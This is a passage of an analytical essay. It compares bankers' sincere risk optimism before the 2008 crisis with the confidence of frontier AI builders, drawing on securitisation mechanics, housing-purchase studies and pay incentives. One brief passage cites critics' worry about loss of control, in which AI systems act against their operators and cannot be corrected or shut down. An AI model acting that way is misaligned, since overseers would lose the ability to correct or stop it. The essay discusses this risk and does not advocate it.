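# Bank risk optimism before the 2008 financial crisis as a comparison for the builders of advanced AI

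## The bank losses of 2007 and 2008, and what the comparison with AI builders claims

In 2007 and 2008, some of the largest banks in the United States and Europe lost hundreds of billions of dollars on investments tied to American home loans. Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch sold themselves to stronger rivals, and governments rescued many of the others. The executives who ran these firms had spent their careers in finance, and several owned large stakes in their banks. By most accounts, they had thought the danger was small. Some writers now see a similar pattern at the companies building the most capable AI systems, whose leaders continue work that might end in disaster.

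The comparison concerns tail risk, which is the chance of a rare, very large loss, and risk optimism, which is a sincere belief that a danger is smaller than the evidence suggests. Someone who knows the danger and hides it is not a risk optimist, and this distinction is important in deciding what lessons to draw from the banks.

### How home loans ruined banks

A bank that lends to a home buyer and keeps the loan takes the loss if the buyer stops paying. In securitisation, a bank would instead buy several thousand mortgages, move them into a separate legal entity, and have that entity sell investors claims on the borrowers' monthly payments. The bank collected fees and got its cash back, which it could lend again.

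Each claim was a tranche, a slice of the pool that takes losses only after the slices below it are used up. In a hypothetical $100 million pool, investors in the bottom tranche absorb the first $5 million of losses, investors in the middle tranche absorb the next $5 million, and investors in the top tranche hold the remaining $90 million. If defaults cost the pool $7 million, the bottom investors lose everything, the middle investors lose $2 million, and the top investors lose nothing. Rating agencies, which grade debt by how likely it is to be repaid, gave top tranches their best grade, AAA.

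Middle tranches were harder to sell, so banks bought them from many mortgage pools, put them into a new vehicle called a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), and divided that into tranches too. Banks treated the top one, the super-senior tranche, as almost free of risk.

An example shows how strange that belief was. Suppose a CDO holds only middle tranches like the one above, from a hundred different pools, and its super-senior investors lose money only once the CDO has lost 40 percent of its value. If every pool loses 7 percent, every middle tranche loses 40 percent, and the super-senior investors still lose nothing. If every pool loses 10 percent, only three percentage points more, the middle tranches and the super-senior tranche are all worthless. The super-senior investors' safety therefore depended on the hundred pools not all going bad together, and the banks' risk models greatly underestimated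 the chance that they would.

Securitisation was meant to pass loans on to others, but banks kept these tranches mostly because few others wanted them. A super-senior tranche paid only slightly more interest than a bank paid to borrow, which was too little for most investors. But a bank earned its fees on a CDO only if every slice was taken, so it sold the riskier slices and kept the top one. Capital rules, which set how much of the funding for each asset must come from a bank's owners, required very little for AAA debt. Some banks also bought insurance on their super-senior holdings, much of it from the insurer AIG. At the end of September 2007 Citigroup held about $43 billion of super-senior claims on CDOs, many of them built from subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with weak credit histories.

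Losses on these holdings were fatal to firms because of leverage, the practice of funding assets mostly with borrowed money, which lets a small fall in the assets' value wipe out the owners' stake. The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders*, puts the leverage of the firms holding the risky assets at 30 to 40 times or more. At 40 times, a firm has $2.50 of its own money behind every $100 of assets, so a fall of 2.5 percent leaves it with nothing. Furman also notes that these firms funded long-term loans with overnight borrowing. A nervous lender could decline to lend again the next morning without having to prove that the assets were bad. The firm then had to sell whatever it could at whatever price it could get, which lowered the value of the same assets at every other firm that held them.

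The bank losses began with a downturn in house prices. The 20-city Case-Shiller index, which tracks repeat sales of the same homes, rose about 100 percent from 2000 to 2006 and then fell by more than 30 percent by 2011. Many subprime loans carried a low interest rate for two or three years and a much higher one afterwards. Borrowers expected to refinance before the rate rose, which was possible only while the house was worth more than the debt. Once prices stopped rising, they could no longer refinance, and defaults climbed.

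Furman writes that in 2006 many people already worried that house prices were too high. Investors, rating agencies and regulators worried little, however, about the AAA securities that banks had built out of the mortgages and that firms were pledging as collateral for overnight loans. Without those securities, in his view, the fall in house prices would have cut home building badly but would not have caused a financial crisis. If he is right, the mistake that led to the crisis was in the part of the system that insiders had designed themselves and thought they understood best.

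The main events ran as follows. A write-down is a cut that a firm makes to the stated value of something it owns.

- **June 2004.** The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, begins to raise its interest rate from 1 percent. Two years later the rate stands at 5.25 percent.
- **Mid-2006.** House prices peak.
- **April 2007.** New Century, one of the largest subprime lenders, files for bankruptcy.
- **June to August 2007.** Two hedge funds run by Bear Stearns collapse. The French bank BNP Paribas stops withdrawals from three of its funds because it can no longer value their American mortgage securities.
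- **October 2007 to January 2008.** Merrill Lynch announces write-downs of $7.9 billion for a single quarter, and Morgan Stanley follows with $9.4 billion. Citigroup reports $18.1 billion for the last three months of 2007. The Swiss bank UBS loses more than $18 billion on American mortgages over the year. The chief executives of Merrill Lynch and Citigroup leave within a week of each other.
- **March 2008.** JPMorgan Chase agrees to buy Bear Stearns, with support from the Federal Reserve.
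- **September 2008.** The US government takes control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy on 15 September, as Merrill Lynch agrees to sell itself to Bank of America. The Federal Reserve lends AIG $85 billion the next day.

### The argument about AI builders

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Critics have two forms of disaster in mind.

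One is loss of control, in which AI systems act against the intentions of the people who run them and nobody can correct them or shut them down. Some AI builders worry about this too. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has reproduced a 2026 statement whose signatories include chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The signatories see a real risk that AI capabilities will accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

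The other is mass-casualty misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to kill on a large scale. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini describes the view that models far better than today's would let one individual produce a bioweapon by supplying knowledge and skill that no single person has.

Neither has happened, and perhaps neither will. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that his concerns could turn out to be moot and that he does not mean to present them as certain or even likely.

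Set out with its premises, the argument from the banks runs like this:

1. Before 2008, capable and well-informed people with a great deal to gain underrated a disaster that they were helping to cause.
2. Their position explains much of the error: how their firms paid them, what their rivals were doing, how they measured risk, and whom they listened to.
3. The people who run frontier AI developers are in a similar position.
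4. So outsiders should discount those people's confidence that they can keep the danger in hand.

The bank comparison can give listeners a reason to discount AI builders' reassurance, but it is not evidence that AI is dangerous. Suppose a listener starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that some technology is seriously dangerous, and that its builders would sound confident 90 percent of the time if it were safe but only 30 percent of the time if it were dangerous. Hearing them sound confident should then lower the listener's estimate to a little under 4 percent. If pay and rivalry would instead make them sound confident 90 percent of the time in either case, their confidence carries no information and the estimate should stay at 10 percent. The comparison can therefore cancel the reduction that expert assurance would otherwise justify, but anyone who wants to argue for an estimate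 above the listener's starting point needs evidence about AI itself.

The third premise is awkward too, because AI leaders have often said in public that the danger is grave. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, issued a one-sentence statement that most of the major figures in the field signed. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* gives the text, which begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". People who sign that are not claiming that AI is safe, so the confidence that might be discounted must be narrower. It must be a leader's belief that his or her own company can keep building such systems and manage the danger well enough for the work to be worth doing.

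### Who has drawn the comparison

Most writers start from the split between who gained and who bore the losses, and few put the comparison in the form above. In his TED talk *How synthetic biology could wipe out humanity*, the author and entrepreneur Rob Reid (2019) argued that society should not ask a tiny group of experts both to contain a technology and to exploit it, because it had already tried that with the financial system. He said the experts had cut corners, loaded enormous risks onto everyone else and kept the gains. The talk was about engineered pathogens and did not extend the point to AI, but the same structure is easy to recognise in a company that both builds a powerful model and judges whether it is safe to release.

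Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords, applies the same complaint to AI. In The House's *We are ignoring all the warnings about AI*, she writes that people ignored warnings before 2008, and that the gains stayed private while the public took the losses. She thinks this is happening again. But her AI examples are mainly copyright, public data and chatbots that harm children. These are real grievances, but they are far from tail risks, and most are already visible.

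A second group of writers looks at how hard the products are to understand. A recruitment notice from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006* (2026), opens with a speech that Raghuram Rajan gave in August 2005. Rajan was then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, and he was speaking to central bank governors and other senior officials at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. He argued that financial instruments had become so complex that even their creators no longer fully understood the risks, that risk had moved to institutions the supervisors were not watching, and that pay rewarded short-term results over long-term stability. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary who was there, called Rajan's premise slightly Luddite. The speech is useful evidence on the first premise of the comparison because it shows that a clear warning reached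 the right people two years before the losses.

*Managing Systemic Risks in Tech*, published in 2023 by the business school INSEAD in INSEAD Knowledge, draws a related parallel. It says that finance and AI both depend on opaque mathematical models, which the executives who use them understand little and boards and regulators understand even less. That description fits a bank chief executive in 2006 rather well, but it fits a frontier AI developer less well, since some of the people in charge there are researchers who helped to invent the methods. Still, no one, including those researchers, can yet fully explain why a trained model behaves as it does.

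Mendonca and Baily, writing on interest.co.nz, compare the structure of the two industries. They say both have extreme concentration, deep ties between the main players, and critical infrastructure with single points of failure. They consider the risks manageable and mostly draw regulatory tools from the banking crisis. Their comparison doesn't depend on AI executives misjudging the danger.

These writers disagree, mostly without saying so, about whether the bankers were dishonest or mistaken. Reid speaks of stewards who became corrupt. Kidron recalls filming a senior American bank executive in the 1980s who said that deregulation would "end in disaster" and that meanwhile there was a lot of money to be made. If most bankers in 2006 also saw the danger, the lesson for AI is about honesty and punishment, and a candid AI executive would deserve to be believed. But if they sincerely believed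 their own optimism, even a completely honest assurance from the builder of a dangerous technology is weak evidence of safety. The four-step argument relies on this second reading.

The comparison does not depend on whether AI investment is a financial bubble. Furman addresses that question, arguing that losses on AI would probably not spread through the financial system as mortgage losses did. AI companies could repay every lender and still build something catastrophic, or go bankrupt having hurt only their investors.

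### How to test it

Outcomes cannot show whether the comparison holds, because the banks' disaster happened and the feared AI disaster has not. INSEAD Knowledge makes a related practical point, that financial firms can draw on data from earlier crises while AI has no such history.

That leaves mechanisms, and each needs its own test. The first step is to name the mechanism precisely enough that someone can check for it, as with "a bonus that rises with this year's profit and never falls with later losses" rather than "greed". The second is to see whether the evidence from the banks supports it. Almost any feature of a failed bank looks like a cause afterwards, so the useful evidence compares banks that had more of the feature with banks that had less, or shows what particular people knew and did at the time. The last step is to look for the same mechanism at AI developers. That part of the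 comparison holds if the mechanism is present there, but a similar-looking result, such as a confident chief executive, is not enough to show that it is.

The comparison can fail in two ways. A mechanism that damaged the banks may have no counterpart at AI developers. Or AI developers may share a feature that people often blame for the 2008 crisis, but that made little difference according to the bank data.

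## Whether bankers believed their own optimism, and what AI builders say they believe

There are two main explanations of what the bankers were thinking. One, presented in the documentary *Inside Job*, is that people inside the banks saw the crash coming and carried on because they received bonuses every year and the losses would fall on somebody else. The other is that they mistakenly expected house prices to keep rising, or at worst to level off. If they had been right, most of the loans and securities would have been fine. Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012) defend the second explanation in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* and describe a "bubble fever" among both borrowers and lenders.

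The bankers' words can't settle whether they believed their own optimism. Those who sold mortgage securities had to sound confident about them, and anyone who admitted afterwards to having known better would risk a lawsuit. Better evidence would come from private decisions that bankers made with their own money and nothing to sell, such as buying a house.

### What securitisation staff did with their own homes

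*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) used public records to track all the homes bought and sold from 2000 to 2010 by 400 people who worked on mortgage securities. The American Securitization Forum, a trade group, had published online the names of the 1,760 people registered for its annual conference in Las Vegas at the start of 2006. The researchers drew names from that list until they had 400 people whose property records they could trace. They deliberately took more people from the firms at the centre of the crisis, such as Lehman Brothers, Citigroup and AIG. Most were vice presidents or managing directors, the mid-level staff who traded and priced the securities.

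They compared the securitisation staff with two other groups of 400. The first was equity analysts who covered large companies other than homebuilders. The analysts worked for similar firms and also benefited from the boom, but their jobs gave them no special insight into the mortgage market. The second was lawyers who did not practise real-estate law, matched to the staff by age and location.

If the securitisation staff knew that a crash was close, their own housing decisions should have shown it in at least one of four ways. They might have sold homes in 2004 to 2006, before prices fell. Timing a peak is hard, so they might instead have held off moving to more expensive homes or buying second ones. Their property dealings over the decade should have earned more than other people's. And they should have bought cheaper homes relative to their incomes, knowing that their bonuses would not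 last.

The researchers found none of these. In 2005, for every 100 homeowners in each group, the securitisation staff sold 2.4 homes without replacing them, compared with 4.4 for the analysts and 6.0 for the lawyers. They also made 12.1 second-home and trade-up purchases per 100 homeowners, compared with 7.0 for the analysts and 8.2 for the lawyers. After the researchers adjusted for age and for already owning several homes, the gap with the analysts was statistically significant, but the gap with the lawyers was not. The safest reading is that the securitisation staff were at least as keen on housing as other well-paid people.

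House prices in Los Angeles rose more than 170 percent between 2000 and 2006, against about 110 percent in New York, so anyone who could recognise a bubble should have been most careful about buying in Southern California. But in 2004 and 2005, the securitisation staff there made 0.218 more home purchases per homeowner a year than the analysts, compared with a difference of only 0.055 around New York. The California figure comes from just 52 people, so its exact size is uncertain.

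Cheng and colleagues measured performance by comparing what each person earned on property with what they would have earned by keeping the homes they owned in early 2000 and never trading. Trading lowered returns in all three groups, by 2.7 percentage points more for the securitisation staff than for the analysts. Within the securitisation group, people at firms that issued and sold mortgage securities did about 6 percentage points worse than people at firms that invested in them. This is some evidence against the idea that the sellers had recognised the flaws in what they were selling.

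They also did not buy more cautiously relative to their incomes. Their homes cost 3.4 times their income on average in 2004 to 2006, up from 3.2 before, and the analysts' ratio rose by the same amount. This is the weakest of the four tests because the incomes come from mortgage applications and probably leave out part of their pay.

Securitisation staff may have bought some of these homes simply because they had more money. Among those who bought homes, their average income was 37 percent higher in 2004 to 2006 than in the four years before, compared with 16 percent for the analysts, and someone might spend a large bonus on a beach house without any view about prices. But home sales in 2007 and 2008 suggest that securitisation staff expected the good years to last and bought houses they could afford only while the boom continued. In a supplement to their paper, Cheng and colleagues found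 that securitisation staff lost or changed jobs slightly less often than analysts in those two years, at about 20 percent a year against 25 percent. Securitisation staff who lost or changed jobs sold homes at a much higher rate than analysts who did, while there was almost no difference between the groups among people who kept their jobs.

The researchers also checked whether the staff had passed the risk to their mortgage lenders. The staff had not borrowed more heavily than usual or favoured states where a lender can take the house but not the borrower's other assets.

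The researchers acknowledge the study's main limits. The people they studied were not subprime borrowers, so their home purchases can't show what they thought about subprime loans. A trader could consider the loans in a pool hopeless and still think his own house in Connecticut was a good buy. The researchers also couldn't see anyone's full finances, so some of the 400 may have bet against housing in a brokerage account, though such bets were costly and difficult.

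The study has two other limits that matter for the comparison with AI. It tests whether people thought a crash was likely and close, so someone who put the chance at 15 percent and bought a second home anyway would look the same in the data as someone who had never considered a crash. It also covers mid-level staff, not the people who ran the banks, whose shareholdings are separate evidence.

### The alarm bells and the emails

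The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress set up to investigate the crisis, disagreed. It wrote in its 2011 report that "alarm bells were clanging inside financial institutions" and in regulators' offices and neighbourhoods across the country. It added that many knowledgeable executives saw trouble and avoided it.

Lawsuits then produced emails that seemed to prove the point. In January 2007 Fabrice Tourre, a Goldman Sachs trader who worked on CDOs, wrote to a friend that "the whole building is about to collapse anytime now". In March 2007 Morgan Stanley employees jokingly suggested names for a CDO they were putting together, including "Subprime Meltdown" and "Nuclear Holocaust".

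These emails are damning evidence of dishonesty, but weaker evidence of what bankers believed while they were building up the risk. Both date from 2007, after house prices had peaked and when subprime lenders were already failing, whereas most of the bad loans date from 2005 and 2006. A banker could also despise one product without expecting house prices to fall across the country and bring down the banks. And lawyers chose these messages from an enormous number because they were incriminating. Cheng and colleagues note that such emails rarely come from top executives and mostly come from people who worked on CDOs. They studied the homes of roughly this group, using a sample much closer to random.

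The commission's own evidence partly supports the other explanation. If the executives who saw trouble avoided it, those who ran into it probably had not seen it or had not taken it seriously. The losses also fit this explanation. Of the ten institutions that Foote and colleagues list as having the largest subprime losses by June 2008, six owned companies that made subprime loans. If insiders had been unloading bad loans on outsiders, the insiders should have lost least.

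So some people knew, especially toward the end, but most people close to the market acted as though they didn't. This doesn't settle whether they should have known. According to one of the commission's minority reports, warning signs "are most visible in hindsight".

### Whether anyone could have known

A forecast of foreclosures needs two numbers, one for how strongly foreclosures respond when house prices change and one for how much prices will change. Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2008), in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, write this as

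growth in foreclosures = (response of foreclosures to prices) × (change in prices)

To test whether banks could have foreseen the damage from falling house prices, the researchers built standard default models using only data up to the end of 2004, as an analyst could have done at the start of 2005. When they entered the path that prices actually took, the models predicted a large rise in foreclosures from 2007, although a smaller one than occurred. Analysts could therefore have predicted the damage from falling prices, even though the subprime data covered only a few years and included almost no price falls.

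They then read what the banks' analysts had written at the time and found that most of them had understood this. The clearest example is an August 2005 report, which Foote and colleagues identify as Lehman Brothers'. It set out five possible paths for house prices and gave, for each, a probability and an expected loss on a pool of subprime loans.

| Scenario | Yearly change in house prices | Probability | Loss on the pool |
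|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | up 11% | 15% | between 1% and 6% |
| Modestly aggressive | up 8% | 15% | between 1% and 6% |
| Base | slowing to 5% growth | 50% | between 1% and 6% |
| Pessimistic | flat for three years, then up 5% | 15% | 11.1% |
| Meltdown | down 5% for three years, then up 5% | 5% | 17.1% |

House prices over the next three years did slightly worse than the meltdown path. Gerardi and colleagues put the losses on comparable pools at 17 to 22 percent, so the Lehman analysts were almost exactly right about how much the loans would lose in a meltdown. But they gave the meltdown only a 5 percent probability. At that probability it adds less than one percentage point to the pool's expected loss, whereas at 40 percent it would have added nearly seven, and the loans would have looked like a terrible investment. The analysts did not discuss the meltdown in their text, though their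 figures implied that it would hurt even highly rated securities.

Analysts at another bank wrote in December 2005 that the risk of a national decline in house prices "appears remote", because prices had not fallen over any year since at least 1972. Analysts at a third bank had already pointed out that this was true only if one ignored inflation. One bank's regular updates on house prices were headlined "Continued stabilization" in March 2007, when prices were already falling, and "UGLY!" by November.

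The rating agency Standard & Poor's made the opposite mistake. It considered a severe fall in house prices, of 30 percent for half of a loan pool and 10 percent for the rest, and still expected no downgrades among the pool's investment-grade securities. Analysts at one bank objected that the agency's loss estimate was less than half of theirs, but they too stayed optimistic about subprime.

In a published comment on Gerardi and colleagues, the economist Deborah Lucas accepted the first half of their argument and rejected the second. She wrote that analysts' reports are sales material, and that an analyst who announced a high probability of a housing crash would in effect have been telling clients to sell. She thought many investors must have recognised that large losses were possible and took the risk anyway, because they had little incentive to avoid it.

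The home purchases answer only part of this objection, because people don't buy second homes to impress clients. Lucas's investor thinks a crash is possible but not likely, and that it would be very bad, yet he still thinks the bet is worth taking for himself. His position is between knowing and being mistaken, and it matters for the comparison with AI builders.

The best-known person to judge correctly how likely house prices were to fall was the hedge fund manager John Paulson, who made about $15 billion by betting against subprime mortgages. He had no background in the mortgage market, and Foote and colleagues recount how his firm worked from public data. House prices had risen 1.4 percent a year after inflation from 1975 to 2000 and more than 7 percent a year in the next five years, so they would have to fall by almost 40 percent to return to the old trend. Anyone could have done this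 calculation, but someone is always betting on a crash, and people remember the ones who turned out to be right.

*Reasonable People Did Disagree* (Gerardi, Foote and Willen) concludes that the economics profession did little to counter the rosy forecasts that lenders and borrowers were relying on. Another group of insiders, real-estate lawyers, may have judged the market better. A preliminary draft of *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2012) included a sample of these lawyers, who knew the market well but did not trade in it. They did better with their own homes between 2004 and 2010 than the securitisation staff did. This suggests that taking part in a market distorts judgement more than knowing about it helps, but the result should not carry much weight because the published 2014 paper leaves it out.

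The best evidence comes from *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022), which studied credit booms around the world since the Second World War. When credit and asset prices had both risen quickly over the previous three years, a financial crisis followed within three years about 40 percent of the time, compared with about 7 percent in normal times. Both had risen quickly in the United States before 2008. A national banking crisis isn't the same event as a 5 percent fall in house prices, and the study had the benefit of hindsight because its data included 2008. Still, a 5 percent chance of meltdown looks far too low beside that record.

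This seems to be about the right measure of the error. In 2005, a careful person could have known that a crash was several times more likely than the banks assumed, although nobody could have known that one was coming. Even so, there would more likely than not be no crisis within three years, which helps to explain why so few people built a career on warning of one.

### How a sincere mistake can spread

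The economist Roland Bénabou, in *Groupthink* (2013), built a mathematical model of how many intelligent people can make the same mistake without anyone lying.

1. People in a firm share a project, and each of them receives news about whether it is going well or badly.
2. Someone who receives bad news can face it or suppress it, by looking away, explaining it away or letting it slip from memory.
3. A period of waiting follows, in which people feel hope or dread about how things will end. Suppressing bad news spares a person the dread.
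4. Suppression has a price. Someone who has talked himself out of the bad news goes on putting effort and money into a bad project.
5. How things end for each person depends partly on what everyone else did.

The argument depends mostly on the last step, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a project has gone bad, and each person who carries on with it loses $10,000 by doing so. Each dollar of loss a person expects also causes dread that he would pay 30 cents to avoid. If his colleagues face the facts, they wind the project down and he stands to lose $20,000. Suppressing the news would save him $6,000 worth of dread but cost him $10,000, so he faces the facts too.

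Now suppose his colleagues carry on, so the project grows and he stands to lose $100,000. Suppressing the news now spares him $30,000 worth of dread and still costs him $10,000, so he ignores it. Because each colleague makes the same calculation, either realism or denial can spread through a firm and sustain itself. Bénabou calls the shared denial "mutually assured delusion".

Denial spreads in the model only when other people's denial makes a bad situation worse. A bank funded mostly with borrowed money is a clear case, because if the mortgages are bad, each colleague who buys more of them brings the whole firm closer to failure. When colleagues' misplaced efforts still do some good, they reduce the harm, which makes reality easier to face.

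The model is a possible explanation, but the housing evidence can't confirm it. Cheng and colleagues say their tests do not distinguish between causes of unawareness. The staff may have been in denial, or they may just have been looking at thirty years of data in which prices always went up.

### The objection that 2008 was picked because it ended badly

A list of confident experts drawn only from disasters will make confidence look like a warning sign, because it leaves out the many cases where experts were confident and things turned out fine. For example, before the Large Hadron Collider opened in 2008, critics worried that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The physicists said there was no danger, and they were right.

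This is a fair objection to using 2008 to estimate how often experts lead the world into disaster, because one case cannot establish a rate. But the comparison with AI depends on how people's judgement changes with their position, not on that rate. We can study the effect of position by comparing people within one episode, such as the securitisation staff, analysts and lawyers who all lived through the 2008 crash. Those nearest the danger did not cut back on buying. If they had done so while the others kept buying, their later reassurances would deserve extra trust.

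The objection still has some force. If house prices had risen for another five years, the same home purchases would look like shrewd early purchases by insiders. The researchers interpreted them as unawareness partly because they knew how the boom ended. The study by Greenwood and colleagues is less open to this objection because it starts with booms, including those that didn't end in crisis, and counts how many did. No comparable set of cases exists for AI, and it is hard to see how one could be compiled.

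### What AI builders say about the danger

Bank chiefs in 2006 did not give interviews about the chance that their products would ruin the economy. As late as August 2007, Joseph Cassano, who ran the AIG unit that insured CDOs, told investors that he could not see a scenario "within any kind of realm of reason" in which the unit lost a dollar on those transactions.

Some heads of AI companies talk very differently. In a 2023 podcast, Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 percent, and at an Axios event in September 2025 he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds the Grok models, said in 2024 that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10 or 20 percent. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has declined to give a figure but called the risk more than negligible.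 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

These figures are hard to compare because "really, really badly" could include many outcomes short of extinction, and most of the speakers gave no date. None of them showed a calculation like the one Lehman's analysts made. But even the lowest figure is twice the 5 percent probability that Lehman gave its meltdown scenario, and the outcome would be far worse.

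Others in the industry think the danger is imaginary. Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that talk of an existential threat was "complete B.S." Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in 2017 that people who drum up doomsday scenarios were irresponsible. These two look more like the bankers of 2006, but we can't conclude that they are risk optimists, because AI has no record like the one for house prices to check such beliefs against. If one builder puts the risk at 25 percent and another puts it near zero, at least one of them is badly wrong, and both are running large research programmes based on their estimates.

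Staff at AI companies have also voiced concern. NDTV reported that Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, before his equity had vested, and warned that AI could kill all humans.

### Whether building despite a stated danger is optimism

If an AI company's leader says there is a 25 percent chance of catastrophe and still works on the technology that might cause it, the most charitable explanation is that he thinks leaving the field would raise the risk. He might believe, for example, that the chance is 25 percent if his company stays and 28 percent if it leaves, because less careful rivals would take its place. Staying would then be the safer choice, and he could consistently call the danger grave while continuing to build.

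But the decision then depends on the three-point difference rather than the 25 percent, and outsiders rarely examine what leaders believe about that difference. A leader can be exactly right about the 25 percent and wrong about the difference. Suppose that his company's presence also pushes its rivals to hurry, so that the true risk if it left would be 22 percent. Then he is making the world more dangerous while believing the opposite, and nothing in his public statements would reveal it. Nobody has measured this difference, and it is flattering to believe that one's own company reduces the risk. If the leaders who speak openly about danger are too optimistic about risk, it is most likely because they misjudge this difference.

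The bias could arise even without self-deception. Suppose a thousand researchers each make an honest but rough guess at whether working for an AI developer would do more good than harm, and only those who guess "more good" take the job. The company's researchers will then, on average, overrate the good they do by working there, because those who erred the other way work elsewhere. Resignations like Coxon's strengthen this effect. Some of the banks' optimism may have arisen the same way, since a person who thought mortgage securities were junk in 2004 had good reason to find another job.

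A less charitable explanation is that AI leaders know they are gambling. Lucas gives this explanation for the subprime investors, who she thinks saw that a large loss was possible and took the bet because it suited them. It fits the AI leaders who publish probabilities of disaster better than the "bubble fever" account. They may think that curing diseases and ending poverty is worth a one-in-four chance of disaster, or they may expect to receive more of the gains than of the harm. At a conference in 2015, a few months before he helped to found OpenAI, Altman said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He may have been joking, but the remark is very close to what Baroness Kidron remembers the American bank executive saying in the 1980s.

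The stated probabilities may also not be beliefs in the ordinary sense. People can sincerely say "25 percent" when asked and give it no weight on a normal working day. Warnings can also be useful to a company, since a product that might end the world sounds powerful. Looking at private choices, as Cheng and colleagues did, would be the way to find out, but their method does not transfer. A banker who expected a crash could sell his house, rent for three years and come out ahead. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone has nothing to gain by selling a house, so an AI researcher who keeps buying property may see no point in doing otherwise. Giving up unvested equity is about the closest equivalent, and very few people outside these companies know how often it happens.

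Bénabou's model partly applies here. If advanced AI is dangerous, every company that carries on makes matters worse for the others, and those are the conditions in which denial spreads in his model. But many AI leaders signed a statement about extinction in 2023, which people who deny the danger altogether would not usually do. If denial is at work, it must be sustaining the narrower belief that their own company is helping, which is comforting and would be painful to give up.

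### How much an insider's word should count

The earlier example showed only how a listener should weigh insiders' confidence. Their alarm needs a separate example because the two are far from symmetrical as evidence.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 new technologies are seriously dangerous, so the starting estimate for any one of them is 20 percent. Suppose also that insiders sound confident about 90 percent of the safe ones. They sound confident about 80 percent of the dangerous ones too, because they are paid to build them and work among people who believe in them. These figures are invented, but the securitisation staff's home purchases are a reason to take a figure like the 80 percent seriously.

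Insiders will then sound confident about 720 safe technologies and 160 dangerous ones. About 18 percent of those 880 technologies are dangerous, so hearing the insiders' confidence lowers the listener's estimate of the chance of danger only slightly, from 20 percent to 18.

They will sound alarmed about the remaining 80 safe technologies and 40 dangerous ones. A third of those 120 are dangerous, so hearing alarm raises the listener's estimate of the chance of danger from 20 percent to 33 percent.

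Insiders nearly always express confidence, so their confidence is weak evidence about the danger. Alarm goes against their interests and their surroundings, and it is twice as common when the danger is real as when it is not. A listener can therefore give more weight to an AI leader's warning that "this technology could be catastrophic" than to the same leader's assurance that "we can manage it".

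However, alarm counts as evidence only if it goes against the speaker's interests. Suppose that warnings help to attract investors and talented staff, so insiders would sound alarmed about 20 percent of safe technologies instead of 10. Alarm would then be equally common for safe and dangerous technologies, and the estimate would stay at 20 percent. A chief executive's warning may be self-interested in this way. That is much less likely when someone gives up equity to make the warning, but a large company will probably produce a few such people whatever it is building. A more useful measure would compare the share of staff who leave over safety with the share who do so at companies whose products turned out to be harmless.

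## How pay and share ownership shaped bankers' risk-taking

Sincere optimism and bad incentives can work together, because the effect of a pay scheme on a manager's choices depends on what he believes about the risks. Many people nevertheless treat the two as rival explanations of the 2008 crisis.

### Why a bonus can reward a rare disaster

Suppose a bank manager can make one of two trades this year. The safe one earns the bank $50 million for certain. The risky one has a 95 percent chance of earning $100 million and a 5 percent chance of losing $2 billion. On average, the risky trade loses the bank $5 million, because 95 percent of $100 million is $95 million and 5 percent of $2 billion is $100 million.

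The manager receives 5 percent of any profit as a bonus and pays nothing towards a loss. His contract has no clawback, a rule that lets a firm take back past bonuses. The safe trade brings him $2.5 million. The risky trade brings him $5 million if it works and nothing if it fails, or $4.75 million on average, so he earns more on average by choosing the trade that costs the bank money. Making the possible loss ten times larger would not change his bonus.

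Owning shares in the bank gives him a reason to care about the loss. For each 1 percent of the bank he owns, the safe trade is worth $0.5 million to him and the risky trade costs him $0.05 million, so the safe trade is better by $0.55 million. The risky trade is worth $2.25 million more to him in bonus, so he has to own about 4.1 percent of the bank before the safe trade becomes the better choice.

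This assumes that he knows the true odds. If he believes the chance of the loss is 1 percent, the risky trade seems worth $79 million to the bank, and his shares give him a second reason to make it.

| | Safe trade | Risky trade, 5% chance of loss | Risky trade, 1% chance of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average result for the bank | $50m | −$5m | $79m |
| Average bonus | $2.5m | $4.75m | $4.95m |
| Bonus plus a 5% shareholding | $5m | $4.5m | $8.9m |

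Owning more of the bank makes the banker more careful if he believes the chance of loss is above about 2.4 percent, as a realist would. If he is optimistic and believes the chance is lower, owning more leads him to take more risk.

A manager who repeats the risky trade every year has a 77 percent chance of avoiding the loss for five years. If he does, he will have collected $25 million in bonuses instead of $12.5 million. His record will look exactly like that of someone who has found a good trade, which may persuade him and his bosses that the danger was never very large.

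The 4.1 percent threshold also assumes that the bank's owners have $2 billion to lose (if they have less, lenders or taxpayers bear the rest) and that the manager still holds his shares when the loss arrives. *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform* (Bhagat and Bolton, 2011) gives an example in which he sells first. Each year, a hypothetical trade has a five-in-six chance of earning $500 million and a one-in-six chance of losing $5 billion, so on average it loses about $417 million a year. Only the bank's executives know this. Investors believe a bad year would cost $1 billion, so they expect the trade to earn an average of $250 million a year, and the share price rises. After a good year, the chief executive sells $200 million of his shares. If enough good years come first, he is still rich after the bank fails, and his shares have rewarded him for taking tail risk,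 as a bonus would.

### Whether chiefs with more to lose were more careful

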